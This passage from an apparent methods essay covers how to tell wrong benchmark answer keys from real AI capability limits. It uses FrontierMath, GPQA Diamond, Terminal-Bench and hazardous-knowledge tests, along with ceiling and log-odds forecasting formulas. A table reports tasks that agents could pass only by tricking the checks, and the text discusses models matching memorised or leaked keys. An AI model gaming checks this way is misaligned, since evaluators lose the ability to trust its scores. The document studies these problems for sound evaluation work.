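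In all three cases, the model seems to have had the necessary physics knowledge. It strayed from the question or didn't check whether its reasoning covered every case, which is a narrower limit than being bad at physics. The auditors don't report how many of the 45 questions fit each pattern.

Naming a mistake can mislead because a reviewer who trusts the key will look for an error in any solution that reaches a different answer. In the star question from the physics audit, such a reviewer would have looked for an error in GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answer. A named mistake is convincing only if someone can confirm it without the key, as they can for the shell by checking where its two halves land.

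### Hints and sub-questions

A hint can show which step is missing. For the projectile question, an evaluator could first ask whether the fragments land at the same moment. If the model then solves the problem, it can do the physics but hadn't checked that condition. If it still fails, the evaluator could ask for the landing time of each fragment, then for the distances. A model that answers all the sub-questions correctly but gets the full problem wrong has trouble combining the steps.

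The evaluator also needs a comparison without the hint, since a second attempt may succeed by chance. A neutral prompt such as "check your answer" is a fair control if the model gets the same number of attempts with it as with the hint.

A hint can succeed even when the item is flawed. If the evaluator tells the models that the first sock goes back into the drawer, they will all answer 1/4, which matches the key, but the hint has supplied information missing from the question. A very strong hint can also lead a model to the key's answer when that answer is wrong. Someone who doesn't know the key should therefore write the hints, or at least check that each one follows from the question.

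In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) propose, but have not run, a more systematic test for tasks carried out by software agents. The evaluator would add prepared hints one at a time, keeping the model, budget, tools and number of retries the same. If a small hint reliably turns failure into success, the task may only have lacked context. If the model needs a lot of guidance, the difficulty is more likely to be real.

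### FrontierMath's unsolved problems over time

A later model's success can show that an earlier failure was a real limit, and FrontierMath has the best record of this. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 were beyond the models of the time. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in a single run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Doubling the number of runs from one to two added 5.4 percentage points, but doubling it from 16 to 32 added only 1.5.

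Epoch also counted the problems that any model had solved in any of 127 runs, and found 165, or 57%. It guessed that repeating all these runs many more times would raise the figure to 70% at most. From the remaining 30% it subtracted 10 percentage points to allow for errors in the benchmark, which left 20% of the problems as probably out of reach.

Epoch meant the 10% to be cautious, since it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. But its 2026 review changed or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. The original calculation put all the faulty problems among the 30% that no model would solve, and 43% is too many to fit in that group. So if the 70% estimate was right, models could match the answer keys of some faulty problems, perhaps because the faults were minor. If faults were equally common among solvable and unsolvable problems, about 17% of the benchmark was sound and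 out of reach. If they were concentrated among the unsolvable ones, that figure could have been close to zero.

Repeated attempts couldn't settle whether the failures were a real limit. Epoch AI picked ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, for a total of 132 attempts per problem. All of them failed, which puts the solve rate on each problem below about 2.3%. A wrong answer key would produce the same result, and so might a problem that GPT-5 can solve only rarely. Epoch gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average, and 132 attempts would all fail 88% of the time.

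Some of the apparent limits also depended on which tools a system had. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Epoch thinks search helped because some problems require adapting obscure results from the literature.

Models made quick progress on the 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models had solved eight of them at least once when Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro, which solved another that no other model had. In January 2026, Epoch found issues with two of the problems. One was a grader error, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists GPT-5.2 Pro among the models that had solved that problem. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% and solved one more problem that no model had solved before, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

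Six months later, OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. For problems whose statement, answer key and grading had been sound, the earlier failures were therefore real limits of the earlier models. Those limits were temporary, so a claim that something is beyond "current models" needs a date.

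A later model can match the key for other reasons, such as having seen the answer. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. There is no sign that this helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. Lucky guesses are unlikely because most answers are large integers or complicated expressions. But if AI models helped correct the keys, as abvx reports, a later model's agreement with a corrected key is weaker evidence than it seems.

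A model may also reach the right answer by a route that avoids the difficulty. *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) quotes Epoch's preliminary analysis of a problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve. The model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. Its solution still supports the answer key, but doesn't show that the model could have done the skipped work itself.

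With Tier 4 saturated, some researchers have moved on to problems without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt each at 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved one and disproved another with a counterexample, and the other four models resolved none. Wrong keys can't explain the failures, but no expert has solved these problems either, and Astra's 66 unsuccessful attempts all ended when the budget ran out. The failures show that the other 66 conjectures are beyond what the five models can do in one attempt within these limits, which is much weaker than showing that the models can't resolve them at all.

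### When the evidence doesn't decide

For many items, the reviewers will find neither a fault nor good evidence of a real limit, so the verdict should be "undetermined". Lue Chee Lip and colleagues show that this can be common even with far better records than most question benchmarks keep. They examined 125 tasks from Terminal-Bench 3 that no agent had completed without cheating. In this benchmark, agents work with files and programs on a computer, and each task comes with a reference solution that should pass the benchmark's own checks.

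They applied a fixed series of tests to each task and stopped at the first one that gave a verdict.

| Finding | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| The reference solution itself fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents can pass only by tricking the checks | 4 |
| The reference solution passes, and none of the faults above turned up | 78 |
| The records don't establish that a valid solution would pass | 21 |

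The researchers deliberately call the 78 tasks "certified-unsolved candidates" rather than hard tasks. If certification required at least two successful runs of the reference solution, only 25 would qualify, because the record contains only one run for each of the other 53. An agent may also have spent its time installing software and never reached the difficult part.

They also warn against treating an undetermined task as halfway between hard and faulty. The task is hard, faulty, or both, and the evidence doesn't show which. The same applies to questions with answer keys. Suppose reviewers find that 50 of 80 shared failures come from flawed items, have positive evidence of a real limit for 12, and can't decide about 18. The number of real limits is then between 12 and 30. Counting the undecided items as hard would give 30, and dropping them would give 12, but neither figure would show the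 reviewers' uncertainty.

Reviewers may mark difficult cases as undetermined to avoid working them out, especially outside their own field. An evaluator should record what is missing for each undetermined item, such as a second solution, a rerun with tools or a specialist in the right field. These items are also the first to retry when a new model comes out, since a correct derivation that someone can check may settle them in minutes.

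## How the verdicts change the score ceiling and the capability trend

Once each shared failure has a verdict, even "undetermined", the evaluator can easily recompute the scores. But near the top of the scale, a dozen items can shift a forecast by most of a year, and reviewing only the failures pushes the scores in one direction.

### The formula for a marked score

A model's marked score combines its results on items with right keys and on items with wrong ones:

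observed = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Here e is the share of items with a wrong key, a is the model's accuracy on the other items, and m is the chance that its answer matches a wrong key. A fully capable model has a = 1, so the ceiling is

ceiling = (1 − e) + e × m = 1 − e(1 − m)

The value of m depends on the item and the model. A model that works out the right answer to an open question won't match a wrong key, so m is 0. If the right answer is missing from four printed options, the model has to pick one of them, and m may be around 0.25. For a model that has memorised the key, m is 1. If 6% of the keys are wrong, the ceiling is 94% in the first case, 95.5% in the second and 100% in the third.

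Published ceilings usually assume that m is 0. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, cites a ceiling of about 96% for ArabicMMLU, an Arabic exam set. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, which would put that benchmark's ceiling at 93.5%. The true ceiling is probably a little higher, because some of those errors are unclear questions on which a good model may still match the key.

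Item response theory contains the same limit. In the four-parameter curve that Land and Bikel fitted to each item, d is the rate at which very strong models match the key. On a sound item that these models can solve, d is 1. On an item with a wrong key, d is m. Averaging d over the whole benchmark gives (1 − e) × 1 + e × m, which is the ceiling. A forecaster can build this into the S-shaped curve from the introduction:

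score = e × m + (1 − e) × σ(α(C − D))

This curve levels off at the ceiling instead of at 100%. The curve helps only if e comes from a review of the items. A forecaster who fits the upper limit to the scores will get a limit near the level where the scores have stalled, whatever the cause. Benchmarks A and B from the introduction would both get a limit of 92%.

### From 92% to 98%

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items. The best model solves 184, and the other 16 are shared failures. Reviewers find that 10 of the 16 have wrong keys and that the model answered them correctly. They drop 2 ambiguous items and judge the last 4 to be real failures. The model now has 194 right answers out of 198, so its score rises from 92% to 98%.

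A six-point difference can matter more than it seems to, because forecasters often work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. In the S-shaped curve, the log-odds of the score equal α(C − D), so they rise linearly with capability.

- As marked: ln(184/16) = 2.44
- Corrected: ln(194/4) = 3.88

The correction adds 1.44, as much as a rise from 50% to 81%.

Now suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model reaches 95%, which is a log-odds of 2.94. The best model of a year ago had a marked score of 80%, or 160 of 200. It had also given the right answer to 8 of the 10 items with wrong keys, so its corrected score is 168 of 198. A forecaster draws a straight line through the two log-odds values:

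| | Model of a year ago | Current model | Rise per year | 95% reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As marked | 1.39 | 2.44 | 1.06 | In about six months |
| Corrected | 1.72 | 3.88 | 2.16 | About five months ago |

The correction moves the crossing date eleven months earlier, from the future into the past. The marked score can't reach 95% in six months either, because right answers can match the key on only 188 of the 200 items. That puts the ceiling at 94%, so a developer waiting for a marked score of 95% would never see it.

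The older model needs the same correction as the new one. If the forecaster corrects only the current score, the rise per year comes out at 2.50 instead of 2.16, and progress looks faster than it was. Old responses are often lost, though. In that case the forecaster can rearrange the formula:

a = (observed − e × m) / (1 − e)

With e = 6% (the 10 wrong keys plus the 2 ambiguous items) and m = 0, the shortcut gives 85.1% for the old model and 97.9% for the new one. Their log-odds are 1.74 and 3.83, close to the values from the item-by-item correction. Near the ceiling, the shortcut is very sensitive to small changes in e. The new model's log-odds would be 3.42 if e were 5% and 4.52 if it were 7%. At 8%, the model would appear perfect and its log-odds would be infinite.

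### Reviewing only the failures

In this example, nobody checked the 184 items the model passed. If any of those items has a wrong key, the model got credit for a wrong answer, and reviewing only the failures doesn't remove that credit. The corrected score can therefore only rise or stay the same, even if the benchmark's errors helped the model as much as they hurt it.

Guo measured how much this matters on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet. Lenient scoring accepted the benchmark's own labels as well as any class that the human relabelling had found in the photograph. Under this scoring, the best of the 103 classifiers rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepted only the classes that the relabelling had found. On the 4,767 images that contain an ImageNet class, the same classifier rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be chance, since the 95% interval for the gain runs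 from −0.2 to 2.2 points.

Strict scoring turned 26% of the classifier's errors into successes, which added about 9.3 points, and 13% of its successes into errors, which took away about 8.4. Someone who reviewed only the errors would have missed the loss.

Guo's figures also give a rough value for m. About 32% of the images have no correct label. The best classifier's measured accuracy was 62.5%, and 51% of its errors were on those images. These errors cover 19% of all images. On the remaining 13%, the classifier matched a wrong label, so m is about 0.4 (13/32). Its accuracy on correctly labelled images is then about (62.5 − 13)/68, or 73%. An evaluator who assumed that m was 0 would have calculated 62.5/68, or 92%, and wrongly concluded that the classifier was excellent.

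One-sided reviews are common for text benchmarks, mostly because they require fewer resources. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the 125 medical questions their audit had flagged, every model gained two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro, moved slightly ahead of it.

*Jais 3* used a broader rule in its audit of 15 Arabic benchmark sets. It selected every item that at least one of the strongest baseline models had missed, and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%). The removal rate ranged from 0.6% on a set about culture to 18.2% on a medical one. The broader rule also catches wrong keys that some of the strong models matched, but it misses those that all of them matched, because those questions never reached a judge.

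### Checking a sample of the passed items

The remedy is to review a random sample of the passed items as well, and to weight each group by its size. If N is the total number of items,

e = (failed items × share with wrong keys + passed items × share with wrong keys) / N

In the example, 10 of the 16 failed items had wrong keys. Suppose the reviewers also check a random 60 of the 184 passed items and find one wrong key that the model had matched. That rate suggests about 3 wrong keys among the 184. The estimate of e is then 13/200, or 6.5%. The model loses credit for 3 answers, so its score falls to 191 of 198, or 96.5%, and its log-odds drop from 3.88 to 3.31.

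Finding one wrong key in a sample of 60 means, at 95% confidence, that the 184 passed items could contain from 1 to 14 wrong keys, so the corrected score could be from 90.9% to 97.5%. The 98% from the one-sided review lies outside even this wide range.

The medical audit flagged 125 questions, or 4.1% of the total, but it may have missed many others. Its clean sample of 60 can't rule out a 5% error rate among the 2,524 questions outside its two suspicious groups. That would add another 126 flawed questions and double the overall rate to 8%. The sample also came only from questions that all twelve models had solved, so it doesn't represent all 2,524.

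*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, uses the same kind of weighting. Two sources of evidence agreed on the label for 62.3% of the test clips. A listener's check put label accuracy at 99.3% on those clips and 93.5% on the disputed 37.7%. The weighted average is 97.1%, and a model that scored much higher would have to match some of the wrong labels. The best model reached only 86%, so wrong labels weren't yet limiting its score. The estimate rests on one listener and 197 clips, and three of the listener's verdicts turned out to be wrong.

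Reviewing passed items need not be expensive. In an undated post on NYU's website, one of GPQA's creators recalls paying experts almost $100 an hour and gives a rough breakdown that includes 15 minutes for each expert check. At that rate, two checks on each of 60 items would take 30 hours and cost about $3,000, though hard questions take longer.

### GPQA Diamond and its supposed ceiling

GPQA Diamond has had several supposed score ceilings, and models have passed them. The first comes from the same NYU post. Across all the questions collected for GPQA, experts who tried to answer one another's questions agreed with the question writer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert's comments showed that the expert had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to about 74%, so up to 26% of the questions might be faulty.

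The Diamond subset should be much cleaner. It includes a question only if both experts matched the key, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. But two people can agree on a wrong answer, or reach the right one for a bad reason. The post's author therefore puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%, and guesses that false agreement is rare.

Scores rose past 74% without slowing down. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a table of results dated 1 September, OpenAI's o1 has 73.2%, o3 has 84.1% and GPT-5.2 has 91.7%. Six models score above 93.5%, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Below them, eleven models from seven developers score between 92% and 93.5%, a cluster that would look very much like a ceiling at about 93% without those six higher scores. The Gemini model dates from February 2026, and some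 models in the cluster, such as Claude Fable 5.1, came out months later.

A score of 95.45% means 189 of the 198 questions, with nine misses. Rearranging the ceiling formula gives the largest error rate that fits such a score:

e ≤ (1 − observed) / (1 − m)

| Chance of matching a wrong key (m) | Most wrong keys that fit nine misses |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 (4.5%) |
| 0.25 | 12 (6.1%) |
| 0.5 | 18 (9.1%) |
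| 0.82 | About 51 (26%) |

For 26% of the keys to be wrong, the model would have to match more than four out of five of the wrong keys. A ceiling of 93% is harder to rule out. It would mean that about 14 keys are wrong and that the model matched at least 5 of them. A model that guessed among four options on those 14 questions would match at least 5 of the wrong keys 26% of the time. But a strong model has little reason to guess if the right answer is among the options, so it is more likely that fewer than 14 keys are wrong.

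Some direct evidence of faults exists, but not enough to estimate an error rate. Land and Bikel's method marked 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions as suspicious because weak models answered them almost at random while strong models settled on a plausible wrong option. A good trap question would produce the same pattern, and Land and Bikel assumed that all the GPQA keys were right because only specialists could judge them. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* checked three questions by hand and found independent evidence that one had a wrong key. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

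According to the NYU post, a model that passes a true ceiling has become better at predicting the mistakes that question writers make. This doesn't have to involve cheating. One physics question attributes Kraus operators to a quantum state, when they describe a process that changes the state, and it also contains a wrong formula. A physicist who contacted the post's author could still tell that the keyed option was correct. A question can therefore contain a mistake and still have a right key, which is one reason an estimate of faulty questions may be far higher than an estimate of wrong keys.

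One worry is that a model has learned the wrong keys from leaked data. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of how well models pick the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence, describes a test for this. When the labels are corrected, a model's accuracy on the changed items should fall if it memorised the old labels, because it will keep giving the old answers, and rise if it worked out the answers itself.

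Rewriting the questions is another way to check for memorised answers. *VeRA* (2026) turned the 198 GPQA Diamond questions into 871 variants, and 16 models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants. If the models had relied on memorised answers, they should have done worse on the variants. But *VeRA* doesn't treat this comparison as a test of familiarity, partly because language models had validated the variants' answers. None of the 16 models scored above 87% on the originals, so the result can't show whether models that score above 93% rely on memorised answers.

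For those models, the quickest check is to read the responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 amounts to four questions. If the responses that newly match the key contain derivations an expert can follow, those keys were probably right and the 93% plateau was a real limit for the other models. If a response argues for one option and then picks the keyed one, or gives no argument, a leak becomes more likely. New models will add little to this record, because Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new releases.

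### Questions about hazardous subjects

A mistaken ceiling matters most on tests of dangerous knowledge, because it can permanently keep a score below a safety threshold. WMDP is a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, and LAB-Bench covers skills used in biological research.

Evaluators can't simply borrow e from another benchmark, because it varies widely by subject. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found some kind of error in 57% of the virology questions examined, compared with an estimated 6.49% of questions in MMLU as a whole. The paper gives the share of virology questions with wrong keys as 30% in one place and 33% in another. With m = 0, the ceiling would be 67% to 70%, and unclear questions could lower it further. These are ordinary exam questions about viruses and don't test dangerous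 skills. Someone who saw scores on them stall at 70% could easily have concluded that the models were weak in virology.

Evaluators can also make the mistake of trusting the models' majority answer over a correct key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged 1,140 questions from several cybersecurity benchmarks because most models disagreed with the key. An automated verifier with access to a search engine checked 998 of them. It confirmed 238 wrong keys (23.8%) and classified 653 flags (65.4%) as false alarms. If those findings are correct, replacing every flagged key with the majority's answer would have made far more keys wrong than right. The 23.8% applies only to flagged questions, so it isn't the error rate of the benchmarks.

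Developers have good reason to keep hazardous questions secret, but they can publish the results of a review without revealing the questions. Outsiders could estimate e if developers reported how many failed items and how many passed items the reviewers checked, and how many wrong keys they found in each group.

### Which mistake costs more

If an evaluator mistakes a real limit for a key error, the corrected score comes out too high. A developer may then restrict a model unnecessarily, which costs money and shuts out researchers with legitimate questions. If the evaluator mistakes a key error for a real limit, the score comes out too low, and a dangerous model may be released without the safeguards it needs. The risks are reversed for a hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant, because patients suffer if the score is too high.

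This gives a rule for undetermined items. Let p be the probability that the key is wrong and the model was right. Counting the item as solved has the lower expected cost if

p > cost of overestimating / (cost of overestimating + cost of underestimating)

If underestimating a dangerous model is nine times as bad as overestimating it, the evaluator should count an item as solved whenever p is above 10%. If overestimating it is nine times as bad, p has to be above 90%. Nobody knows exactly how much worse one mistake is than the other, but evaluators who use this rule at least have to state which one worries them more.

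The two mistakes also differ in size near the top of the scale. In the 200-item example, the corrected score was 194 out of 198 before any check of the passed items. If 2 of the 10 supposed key errors were real failures, the score should have been 192 of 198, and the log-odds of 3.88 were too high by 0.42. If 2 of the 4 supposed real failures were key errors that the model had answered correctly, the score should have been 196 of 198, and the log-odds were too low by 0.70. On the corrected trend of 2.16 a year, the first mistake overstates progress by a bit over two months, and the second understates it by almost four.

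An evaluator who is unsure about those four items should publish both ends of the range, 97.0% and 99.0%. A team setting safeguards should compare the higher figure with its threshold, and a hospital should use the lower one.
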